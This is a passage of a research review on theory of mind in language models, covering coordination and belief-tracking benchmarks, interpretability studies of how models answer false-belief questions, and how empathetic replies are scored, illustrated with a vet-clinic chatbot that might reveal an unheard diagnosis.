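A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used this idea to test 14 models, pairing each with a copy of itself. In one game, one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon. They win if they pick the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each player knows:

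| Who knows whose profession | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both know | Stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor knows | Scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for the tailor's word, so the tailor has to accommodate |
| Neither knows | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. Most other models did so only about 20–30% of the time when only one player knew, often because that player didn't account for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew, most models nearly always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly without that instruction.

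The models often made mistakes about who knew what in their written reasoning. But Rocca and colleagues also found many cases in which a model described both players' knowledge correctly and still failed to coordinate. These cases are the clearest sign in this study of a gap between what models know and how they act, although another model labeled the errors.

The results are harder to interpret when neither player knows the other's profession. "Bicycle" is a clever answer, but the study had no human participants, so it isn't clear that two people would choose it either. The study also used only ten sets of words.

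### Correcting a user's mistaken belief

The games are artificial, and their players already know that knowledge matters. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more practical test called SynchToM. It has 390 cases, covering software, education, cultural differences and personal preferences, in which a user wants help but misunderstands the situation. The model sees the user's request and up to ten steps the user has taken. It has to infer the user's belief and background and solve the underlying problem.

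In one case, a home cook making Chinese hot pot thinks sesame paste works like a stock cube and can't get it to dissolve in boiling water. InternLM, a small model, answered the request as given and suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste dissolve. GPT-5 corrected the cook's belief by explaining that the paste is a dipping sauce.

When GPT-5 saw all ten steps a user had taken, its average solution score across the four areas rose from 47 to 73 out of 100, while its score for describing the user's beliefs rose only from 60 to 69. A model can apparently get better at fixing a problem without improving as much at explaining what the user got wrong.

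Ruan and colleagues also gave three models the user's true belief, their background, or both. Accurate information generally improved solutions, and information from a different case made them worse, though no average change exceeded seven points. This is some of the most direct evidence that knowing a user's beliefs helps a model help them. But the effect was modest, which suggests that much of the difficulty has other causes, such as not knowing enough about software or Chinese cooking.

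These results call for caution, partly because language models both generated much of the material and graded the answers. When Ruan and colleagues compared the main judge with GPT-5.2, the two judges gave the same score to only half of the solutions, though their scores were within a point on 88%. The prompt also includes an explicit request for the user's belief, so SynchToM doesn't test whether a model would consider it without being asked.

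### When a belief changes

In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested whether six older models could track how a person's beliefs change during a conversation. In one dialogue, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options about what Alex believed before, what Alex believes now and when the belief changed.

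The models identified current beliefs correctly 63.9% of the time, but earlier beliefs only 27.7% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1% on earlier beliefs, which is well below chance, so something was biasing it toward wrong answers. The models identified when a belief had changed 67.5% of the time, so they often detected the change but failed to identify the earlier belief.

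Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a memory effect also seen in people, in which a newer belief interferes with recall of an older one. The whole conversation was still in the models' input, but they could have failed to retrieve the right part of it.

The study can't show whether the problem is specific to beliefs. Testing that would require matched questions about facts that changed, such as the restaurant's booking policy before the owner revised it. If models did equally badly on those, the problem would be keeping track of changes in general. This is plausible, because Sclar and colleagues found that models lose track of plain facts. The dialogues may also have made the newer beliefs easier to find, because speakers flagged each change with words like "actually" or "wait".

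Earlier beliefs matter when someone has just had bad news. If the dog's owner writes again after the vet's call, a good reply may depend on knowing that she had expected a minor infection. If a model retains only her current belief, its reply could reflect that she now knows the diagnosis but miss why it came as such a shock.

### Noticing without being asked

A question like "Does she know the diagnosis?" makes the model's task easier because it indicates that her knowledge matters. Nobody asks the clinic's chatbot this question, so it has to recognize without that cue that she may not have heard the diagnosis.

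The tests in this section come closer to that situation than story questions do, but most still give hints. Slater and colleagues tell the model which belief to produce, and Rocca and colleagues tell it exactly who knows what. SimpleToM's behavior question gives no hint, but the model only has to predict what someone else will do. Ackerman's game and the teaching task come closest, because the model has to act and nobody asks it about beliefs. Even so, their instructions explain at length that players or learners may lack information.

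None of these tests requires the model to comfort anyone, and trying to do so could make it harder to track what the person believes. A warm reply usually acknowledges the specific thing that is upsetting the person. The most specific thing in the dog's file is the lymphoma, so a model trying to be warm might mention it even if the owner doesn't know about it.

The right response to ignorance is also different. In the teaching task and in SynchToM, a model succeeds by giving people the information they lack. The dog's owner lacks information too, but she needs to hear it from the vet. A model that had learned only to supply missing information might notice that she hasn't heard the diagnosis and tell her.

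## What happens inside a model when it answers a false-belief question?

In the models researchers have traced most closely, some components detect that a character's information is out of date, and later ones retrieve the matching answer. Mostly the same components respond to an outdated photograph or a copied list in a computer program. The best-understood mechanism behind false-belief answers therefore doesn't seem specifically social, although other steps might be.

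The evidence on photographs and programs comes from Sahin and colleagues, who studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated part of the work with Google's Gemma-2-27B. Both are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Swapping one component at a time

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers came to accept that they have to change a component of a model to learn what it does. They had earlier tried to explain a model's answer by mapping which words each attention head drew on, but such a map can mislead because the model might give the same answer without a given head.

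Sahin and colleagues test each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads by copying its output from one prompt into a matched one. In the first prompt, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the second, she watches the truck move. They record the head's output at the end of the first prompt, insert it at the same point while the model processes the second, and measure how far the answer shifts.

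The measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. If A is the right answer to the prompt that receives the swap, and B is the answer the swap should produce, then

$$\text{score} = (\ell_B - \ell_A)_{\text{after}} - (\ell_B - \ell_A)_{\text{before}}$$

where ℓ is a logit. A score of 1 means that the swap multiplied the odds of B over A by about 2.7.

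The two stories above differ both in whether Alice's belief is outdated and in the right answer. To separate these, the researchers also built pairs that change only one. With the taco truck, the pairs look like this (right answers in brackets):

| What differs | Story supplying the head's output | Story receiving it | Answer the swap should produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the belief is outdated | Truck goes from Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Truck goes from Juniper to Elm, Alice sees it (Elm) | Juniper |
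| The answer | Truck goes from Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (Juniper) | Truck goes from Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Juniper |
| Both | Truck goes from Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Truck goes from Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it (Juniper) | Elm |

In the top row, "Elm" is the right answer for both stories, so swapping a head that carried only the word "Elm" would change nothing. If the swap pushes the model towards "Juniper", the head must carry something more like "use the old location".

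### Two groups of heads

In Qwen, the attention heads that mattered when only the belief's status changed were mostly in layers 29–35 of 48, while those that mattered when only the answer changed were mostly in layers 36–46. Only five heads were in both groups. The answer heads also came after the belief-status heads in Gemma.

Each type of pair yields a list of 1,920 scores, one per head. The lists for belief status and for the answer correlated at only 0.21. Sahin and colleagues added these two lists head by head, and the sum correlated at 0.98 with the list from pairs where both changed, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the two lists separately. In Gemma, the sum correlated at 0.99. We would expect this if detecting an outdated belief and retrieving an answer are separate steps that each contribute to the result.

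Most heads have little effect, so a high correlation could mean only that the same few layers matter every time. To test this, the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer of Qwen 5,000 times, and the correlation never rose above about 0.45. The addition is only approximate, since the answer heads contributed about a fifth less in the combined pairs than on their own.

### Outdated photographs and copied lists

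The next comparison replaced the beliefs with photographs. Someone photographs the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. Psychologists use the same comparison to test whether the human brain processes beliefs differently from other information.

The code version uses Python code instead of a story, and the model has to predict what list b contains after list a changes. `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a, so b keeps its old values. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so b changes too.

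Mostly the same heads registered an outdated belief, an outdated photograph and an outdated copy in code. Their scores correlated at 0.90 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. These correlations set negative scores to zero, but including them barely changes the results. Belief scores were more similar to code scores than to photograph scores, even though the belief and photograph stories share trucks and street names, so similar wording can't explain the overlap.

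The same heads could still send different signals in each task. For each task, Sahin and colleagues therefore computed the average difference in output between outdated and up-to-date prompts for 22 of the heads that respond to outdated beliefs. They then steered the model with each of these directions. On belief prompts, the direction from the photograph task shifted answers by 23.2 logits, the one from the belief task by 20.9, and the one from the code task by 15.6. Reversing a direction shifted answers the opposite way. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

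| Prompts steered | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

The photograph direction, which was computed without any beliefs, worked about as well on belief prompts as the direction computed from beliefs. Its small lead probably means little, since it comes from only 72 prompts. The other two rows are weaker evidence of a single shared signal. However, the researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on beliefs, which may be why the directions transferred best to belief prompts.

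### How the later heads find the answer

The signal from the earlier heads seems to work partly by directing the attention of the later answer heads. On false-belief prompts, the answer heads normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. When Sahin and colleagues subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts from the model's activity just before the answer heads, those heads attended more to the current location. Adding the difference on true-belief prompts had the opposite effect.

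Redirected attention explains only part of the change in the model's preferences. Each attention head uses a vector called a query to select which earlier tokens to draw on. Restoring the answer heads' original queries undid 21% of the steering effect on false beliefs and 58% on true beliefs, compared with 5–7% for other heads in the same layers. The model's final answers also changed less than its attention did. Steering made the model give the outdated location on 31% of true-belief prompts, but the current location on only 5% of false-belief prompts.

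Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, give a more detailed account of the fetching step, based mainly on Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model appears to work in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
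2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their labels to find the matching record, which gives "second drink".
4. It looks back at the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

The best evidence comes from an experiment with another story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activity at the end of that prompt into the original run. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", which is right for the other story. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activity in those layers must have encoded something like "first drink", which in the original story is Bob's beer.

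If the story says that Carla can observe Bob, the model creates another label linking the two, then uses it to look up information about Bob. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what that information is, because their stories have only two characters.

The two accounts are compatible. In both, the model identifies which item it needs before retrieving it. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their signal selects the old or the current value, and a lookback then retrieves it.

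But the two studies disagree about how much information the signal carries. In the lookback account, the address includes the character's identity, which a model needs to keep Carla's beliefs separate from Bob's. The signal that Sahin and colleagues found distinguishes only old information from current information. Because there were only two possible answers, they can't fully separate a pointer to a location from a general bias towards one answer. Neither study tested what happens when several people hold different outdated beliefs about the same thing.

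### Information a probe can read but the model may not use

Earlier studies relied more on probes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B the BigToM stories, such as the one about Noor the barista, each followed by a statement like "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They trained some probes to predict from an attention head's activity whether the statement was true, and others to predict whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most heads' activity was no help in predicting Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy.

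Steering showed that this readable information wasn't enough to change the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions that Mistral-7B answered correctly.

| Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Noor believes the statement | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| The statement is false | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Noor believes it and it is false | 85 | 66 | 58 |

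Pushing the model towards "Noor believes the statement" had no more effect than a random push. A probe learns whatever pattern best predicts the labels, whether or not the model's later layers respond to it. The model's internal activity also contains many facts from the story, and a probe may combine them in a way the model never does.

The model may still use the information even though the steering attempt failed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality overrode it, which would explain why the combined direction worked. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the combined direction raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Nearly all the net gain came in stories where the model got the true-belief version wrong, so the steering had mostly biased it towards outdated answers.

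Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) extended the probing to 12 models in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. Characters' beliefs were easier to read in larger models and in fine-tuned models, and the difference with fine-tuning was clearest among small models. A probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can find accidental patterns, so they also trained probes on shuffled labels, and these performed at chance.

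They also found that harmless changes to a prompt could make a character's belief harder to read. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that information about what is actually true was more stable. Finally, they improved the models' answers by steering with average differences in activity, without training a probe, so these models respond to some belief-related directions.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows the clearest gap between the information that can be read from a model's activity and the information the model uses. The study used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the activity at each color word classified with perfect accuracy whether the color belonged to Anna's belief or to reality.

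The researchers then looked for the part of the activity at the color words that controls the answer. In three model families, this part stored a color without marking whose it was. Swaps designed to change the model's answer about Anna changed its answer about the real cup almost as strongly, and vice versa.

The choice between belief and reality happened at the end of the question, in a different part of the model's activity. When Steele and colleagues removed that part from OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. Removing a part gives better evidence that the model uses it than steering does, because strong steering can produce an answer through a process the model doesn't normally use.

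This distinction may help explain why models that can say what someone knows often fail to act on it. Suppose a probe detected, in the internal activity of the clinic's chatbot, the information that the dog's owner hadn't heard the diagnosis. The chatbot could still send the condolence if that information didn't affect its reply. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has traced such a failure in a supportive conversation.

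### Is any of this specific to beliefs?

If a model answers false-belief questions with the same attention heads it uses to copy lists, the mechanism is better described as general than as social. It could still be just as useful. For example, if a dog's file records its death but the owner hasn't been told, the same mechanism could help a chatbot notice that the owner's information is outdated and avoid offering condolences.

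The overlap makes control questions about photographs or code more important in any comparison of belief tracking with empathy. Training a model to sound warmer could lower its false-belief scores by damaging its general ability to keep track of information.

Other work also points to a shared mechanism. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found that a component trained to switch between reality and one alternative also worked for other alternatives. The alternatives included beliefs, fiction, the past and counterfactuals, and belief didn't stand out from the rest.

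*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* under another title, found that disturbing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters lowered its theory-of-mind scores, while random disturbances didn't. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs* describes these parameters as "specialized", but according to the abstract it reprints, disturbing them also harmed language understanding and the ability to locate information in the text. The parameters are closely tied to how a model encodes word positions, so disturbing them would plausibly disrupt many processes, including lookbacks, which depend on the order of characters and objects.

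One result looks more like a mechanism for beliefs. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to run experiments on Pythia-1B, a very small model. The prompts contradict a fact the model has learned, such as by saying that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head cut accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the real location stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the real location from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%.

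This double dissociation is between reporting a stated belief and sticking to the facts. The prompt states what James believes, so the model doesn't have to infer anything about his mind. A head that copied place names from the prompt would produce the same result, and it would presumably respond just as well to what a poster said.

Sahin and colleagues note that they tested only one missed change at a time, in three basic stories, and didn't study desires, intentions or beliefs about beliefs. They also point out a confound in the belief and photograph stories, where the outdated answer is always the first location mentioned. A model could therefore answer using a rule like "where the object started".

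The code prompts partly address this, because they allow position to vary separately. In one set, the heads' activity followed the difference between a copy and a second name far more closely than it followed position. Swaps still worked when the researchers matched the answers' positions. But in another set, position predicted the activity better than copying did, and the stories have no matching control.

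They also leave open whether the models have belief-specific circuits that their method didn't find. A likely place to look is earlier in the process, because the swaps change activity at the very end of the prompt, when the model may already have worked out that Alice's information is old. In each task, the model has to use a different clue to tell that information is outdated: the fact that Alice couldn't see the truck, the time of the photograph, or the word "copy". Separate ways of detecting outdated information could plausibly feed into one shared signal.

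According to Pi and colleagues, GPT-4's mistakes with the transparent containers also came from failing to work out what someone knows from what she could see. Prakash and colleagues come closest to tracing that inference, but their stories state directly who can observe whom. Steele and colleagues showed that changing whom a character sees changes the belief a model attributes to her in about 99% of cases, but they haven't located the circuit responsible.

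## How is the quality of an empathetic response measured?

Nearly all scales for rating supportive replies reward expressions of understanding, but few give the scorer a way to check that the understanding is correct. A reply can therefore score well even if it is wrong about what the person knows.

### One message and three replies

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, a measure of empathy designed for online forums where people support one another. It has three scales, each from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The paper's examples are replies to someone about to have an anxiety attack.

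| Scale | Scores 1 | Scores 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that only gives advice or facts scores 0 on all three.

Suppose the dog's owner writes to the clinic's chatbot, "I can't sleep for worrying about Biscuit." By these definitions, the two replies from the start of this report, and a third that is both kind and accurate, would score roughly as follows:

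| Reply | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry about Biscuit's lymphoma. Hearing news like that is heartbreaking…" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "You don't have the result yet. The vet will explain it when you call…" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm so sorry you're having such a hard night. Not knowing must be frightening." | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first and third replies get identical scores, although one reveals a diagnosis and the other takes account of what she knows. The interpretations scale is meant to capture understanding, but it separates a 1 from a 2 by how specific the reply is, and its definitions set no penalty for a wrong inference. A strict rater could refuse to credit a misreading, since the understanding is supposed to come from the person's post, but nothing in this post shows that the condolence is a misreading.

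Researchers often use software to apply the scales. Sharma and colleagues had eight trained crowdworkers label 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, then trained a classifier on the labels. On posts from TalkLife, a peer-support platform, the classifier labeled interpretations correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with about 78% for always answering "none". *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Lee and colleagues that models scoring empathy tend to ignore the original message. A model that ignores the message can't distinguish a correct interpretation of it from one that is confident but wrong.

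### Benchmarks built around emotions

EmpatheticDialogues, an older benchmark, contains 24,850 short conversations that Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) collected from 810 crowdworkers for *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. For each one, a worker picked an emotion word, such as "proud" or "afraid", described a time they had felt that way, and then told the story to a second worker, who saw neither the word nor the description. A model being tested takes the second worker's place.

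Researchers measure how similar the model's reply is to what the human listener wrote, and ask people whether the reply shows "understanding of the feelings of the person talking". Recognizing the general kind of feeling helps a lot, since the listeners' most typical words were "sorry", "oh" and "hear" both for speakers who were sad and for speakers who were devastated.

*Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a wider problem. It examines four benchmarks used to measure empathy (EmpatheticDialogues, DailyDialog, EmotionQueen and EmotionBench) and finds that they mainly test whether a model can identify an emotion or reply in a matching tone. A single empathy score can also hide important differences, since a reply that offers calm concern might score the same as one that mirrors the person's panic.

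Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose adding a short card to each benchmark. Researchers state on the card which theory they are using, which parts of the ability the task exercises, how they score it, and what conclusions the scores support. The card for EmpatheticDialogues lists compassion and appraising someone's situation, while the card for Kosinski's false-belief tasks lists only belief-tracking, so the two benchmarks test different things. Filling in a card takes judgment, and Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues accept that two researchers could fill in the same card differently.

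### Choosing between two replies

*HEART* (2026) uses longer conversations and asks for a choice instead of a rating. It has 300 unfinished conversations between a person seeking support and a supporter, including 20 that the researchers rewrote to make the seeker hostile. People and models write the supporter's next message, and judges choose between pairs of these messages. AI judges also compare each pair on five dimensions:

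- **Human alignment:** does it sound like something a thoughtful person might say?
- **Empathic responsiveness:** does it acknowledge and validate the seeker's feelings?
- **Attunement:** does it follow the specific details and emotional signals in the conversation?
- **Resonance:** does it help the conversation move forward, for example with a relevant question?
- **Task-following:** does it stay within the supporter's role and address what the seeker wants?

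The researchers turn the choices into ratings with a standard model of paired comparisons, in which each writer has a strength θ:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

They then rescale the strengths so that the average is 1500, as in chess ratings. GPT-5 scored 1612, and the best of three human replies to each conversation scored 1510. Under the formula, that gap means GPT-5's reply would beat the best human reply about 64% of the time.

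Attunement comes closest to testing whether the model has understood the person. If the dog's owner had mentioned earlier that she was waiting for the result, a judge could mark the condolence down for ignoring this. EPITOME's raters usually have less context, because they see only one post and one reply.

HEART ratings correlated at 0.70 with a general intelligence index across 15 models, so general ability probably accounts for a good part of them. It doesn't account for everything, since OpenAI's o3 was rated 116 points higher than Google's Gemini 3 Pro despite having the same index score. Some of the researchers behind HEART work at Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second, so an independent replication would be useful.

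### Scoring a conversation against what the person needs

*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI to play a distressed user, following a detailed persona card that covers the user's history, current crisis and emotional needs. The model being tested talks to this user without seeing the card. An AI judge that can see the card scores the model's replies as the conversation goes on.

The judge first rates how much the user needs to be understood, to have their feelings shared, and to be affirmed. These three ratings form a vector P, with zero meaning that no need remains. The judge then marks progress or regress on each need, which gives a second vector v. The score for that stretch of conversation is

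$$\Delta E = v\cdot\frac{-P}{\lVert P\rVert}$$

In words, the model gets credit for moving the user in the direction that would meet their needs.

For example, suppose P is (−6, −12, −12), which has length 18, so the ideal direction is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). A reply that accurately clarifies the user's view and validates their feelings earns one point on each of the first two needs, so its score is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. A reply that validates their feelings but severely misunderstands the user gets −4 on the first need, so its score is −4/3 + 2/3, or about −0.67. Unlike EPITOME, EMPA can therefore score a warm reply that misreads the user below one that says nothing useful.

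However, the size of the penalty depends on the user's needs. If this user had not needed to be understood at the start, the misreading would have brought no immediate penalty, but it would have created a new need for the model to meet later.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scoring by keeping 251 replies fixed and changing the needs on the persona card. Scores fell in 72.5% of cases, which suggests that the judge uses the card. But the median drop was only 0.17, and the researchers had picked replies that started with positive scores, so some would probably have dropped on a second scoring even with the same card. The test also changed what the user needed, not what the user knew, so it doesn't show whether the judge would detect a mistake about the user's beliefs.

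Another test replaced 98 replies with empty ones, such as gushing platitudes, motivational slogans and psychological jargon. EMPA's score fell by 4.36 on average, while a simpler score rose by 1.65. The paper describes the simpler score inconsistently, in one place as an AI judge without a rubric and in another as the strength of a reply regardless of its direction. Either way, the simpler score gave higher marks to replies that sounded more empathetic but helped less.

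### Ratings by clinicians

In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) had two raters with psychiatric training score 4,500 replies, one from each of nine models to each of 500 messages. The raters, who were also co-authors, didn't know which model had written which reply. They rated each reply on six attributes, using a five-point scale. Three attributes made up "cognitive support": guidance (3.80 on average), informativeness (4.11) and safety (4.89). The other three made up "affective resonance": empathy (4.03), helpfulness (4.06) and interpretation (4.85).

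The paper's main conclusion is that models are reliable on the cognitive side and weaker on the affective side. This gap appears only if interpretation counts as cognitive, as it does in the paper's discussion. The averages are then 4.41 for cognitive support and 4.05 for affective resonance. Under the paper's own grouping, they are 4.27 and 4.31.

The scores for individual models are more informative. DeepSeek-Qwen in this table is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

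| | Guidance | Informativeness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.43 | 4.72 | 4.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.37 | 4.67 | 3.99 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 3.53 | 3.76 | 4.31 |
| Qwen-3 | 2.46 | 3.19 | 3.64 |

Gemini gave much better guidance and information than DeepSeek-Qwen, but DeepSeek-Qwen's replies were more empathetic. The raters evidently judged these qualities separately, and a single ability that improves all of them can't explain the pattern. A trade-off in style could explain it, for example if Gemini's replies gave more space to advice and DeepSeek-Qwen's gave more to comfort. In any case, informativeness is different from belief-tracking, as the condolence shows.

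Seven of the nine models averaged at least 4.87 on interpretation, which leaves little room to tell them apart on the measure where a misunderstanding might seem most likely to show up.

### How far do raters agree?

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people choosing at random between two replies will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

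Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. EPITOME's crowdworkers had an average kappa of 0.69, somewhat above the roughly 0.60 that earlier studies reported for face-to-face therapy. Badawi and colleagues do not report agreement between their two clinicians alongside the main results, so it is hard to know how much a difference between models depends on who did the rating.

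In HEART, people agreed with one another on 79.5% of comparisons and with the AI judges on 78.7%. If each reply in a pair wins about half the time, 78.7% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57. In ambiguous cases, agreement between people and AI judges fell to 61.3%, or a kappa of about 0.23, partly because the human raters had no clear consensus for the judges to match.

More worryingly, when the AI judges differed from people, they tended to prefer warm replies that could have fitted almost any conversation. The AI judges agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people, so they may share this bias. Adding a second AI judge is therefore a weaker check than adding a person.

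The human choices may not have been independent of the rubric. According to HEART's main text, the human raters never saw the five dimensions, but the caption to a diagram of the procedure describes them as using the rubric. The AI judges' agreement with the raters would be more impressive if the raters had never seen it.

EMPA also tried human raters, who were asked to read a persona card and judge replies as that person would. The raters disagreed widely, particularly about personas whose lives were unfamiliar to them, such as an elite climber. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that these ratings can't serve as ground truth, but this leaves EMPA without good evidence that its scores match how a real person would feel.

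Good agreement wouldn't settle whether a reply has understood someone, because the raters could all be missing the same information.

### Longer replies and human authors

The best-known early comparison is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). It compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from a public Reddit forum. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

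The higher empathy ratings for ChatGPT may reflect length, since its answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. A longer answer has room for sympathy as well as advice, and it may give the impression that the writer took more trouble. Among the doctors' answers, longer ones got higher empathy ratings, though still lower than ChatGPT's. The doctors were also volunteers typing on a forum, so the study is poor evidence of how they talk to their own patients.

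HEART reduces the length problem by asking both people and models for one to three sentences. Human raters still preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, with the rest tied, so length probably doesn't explain the models' whole advantage. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because the models' instructions included acknowledging feelings, while the human writers' instructions emphasized a natural tone.

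A high rating also doesn't mean that people want empathy from a machine. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht describe an "AI empathy choice paradox", in which people rate AI-written empathy higher than human empathy but choose a human when they can decide who responds. The two results are compatible if people care about the source as well as the words. A clumsy message from a friend shows that the friend spent time on it, but a rating of the text alone doesn't capture that. Text ratings are still the relevant measure for comparing models, but they don't establish how supported someone would feel.

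### Tests and questionnaires designed for people

Researchers can also give models psychological tests instead of rating their replies. *Heartificial Intelligence* reports that large models score higher than people on cognitive empathy but lower on affective empathy, though both findings need qualification.

GPT-4o scored 80% on a multiple-choice test of which emotion a situation would cause, while the best group of psychology students averaged 72%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same as the students. Three models got perfect scores on the Strange Stories, but the human comparison groups were all children aged 5 to 12. GPT-4o also scored higher than people at recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The evidence that models beat *adults* is therefore mainly one model's result on one test. Those models date from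 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

The researchers measured affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, in which people rate how often statements about their feelings towards others apply to them. GPT-4o scored 14 out of 64, compared with an average of 44.6 for female psychology students. Five models scored zero.

Those zeros more likely come from some models declining to answer, which the researchers counted as zero, than from actual answers. Half of the questionnaire's 16 statements describe caring and half describe indifference, with the scoring reversed for the statements about indifference. A model that answered "never" to everything would therefore get 32. To get zero, it would have to claim that it never cares and is always indifferent.

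Even a properly completed questionnaire would be hard to interpret. People answer by recalling how they have reacted to others, whereas a model's answers depend heavily on how its developers trained it to talk about itself. A model trained to deny having feelings will score low whatever happens inside it, and another could score high by imitating a kind person. As with people, such answers are also a poor guide to how well a model would express empathy to someone in distress.

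### Which scales could register a belief-tracking error?

| Measure | What the scorer has | Could a mistake about what someone knows lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | One post and one reply | Not by its definitions, though a strict rater might withhold credit if the post exposes the mistake |
| EmpatheticDialogues | A short conversation | Hardly, because the question is about feelings |
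| HEART | A longer conversation and two replies | Yes, under attunement, if the conversation shows what the person knows |
| EMPA | The conversation and a persona card | Yes, as a misunderstanding, if the card shows what the person knows |
| Clinician ratings | One message and nine replies | Possibly, under interpretation, but most models score close to the maximum |
| Toronto questionnaire | The model's answers about itself | No |

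Even the better scales have rarely been applied to replies that could contain an error like the condolence. In these tests, the model generally learns about the person's situation only from what the person writes, so it can't reveal something the person hasn't heard. It can make other mistakes about beliefs, such as assuming that someone blames himself for a breakup when he blames his partner, and those could lower its score on HEART or EMPA.

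EMPA would need the fewest changes to penalize the condolence. Its persona card has entries for childhood memories, life goals and the kind of comfort the user dislikes, but none for what the user hasn't been told. If the card stated that the owner was still waiting for the result, and the model had access to the dog's file, the judge could mark the condolence down.

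## Does better belief-tracking make replies more empathetic, and does warmth training harm reliability?

Methods that raise a model's theory-of-mind scores have made its supportive replies slightly more empathetic at best, and most of the gain came from prompts that may change a reply's style directly. Training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate, but researchers disagree about whether the warmth itself is the cause. Nobody seems to have measured how warmth training affects belief-tracking.

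### Raising theory-of-mind scores

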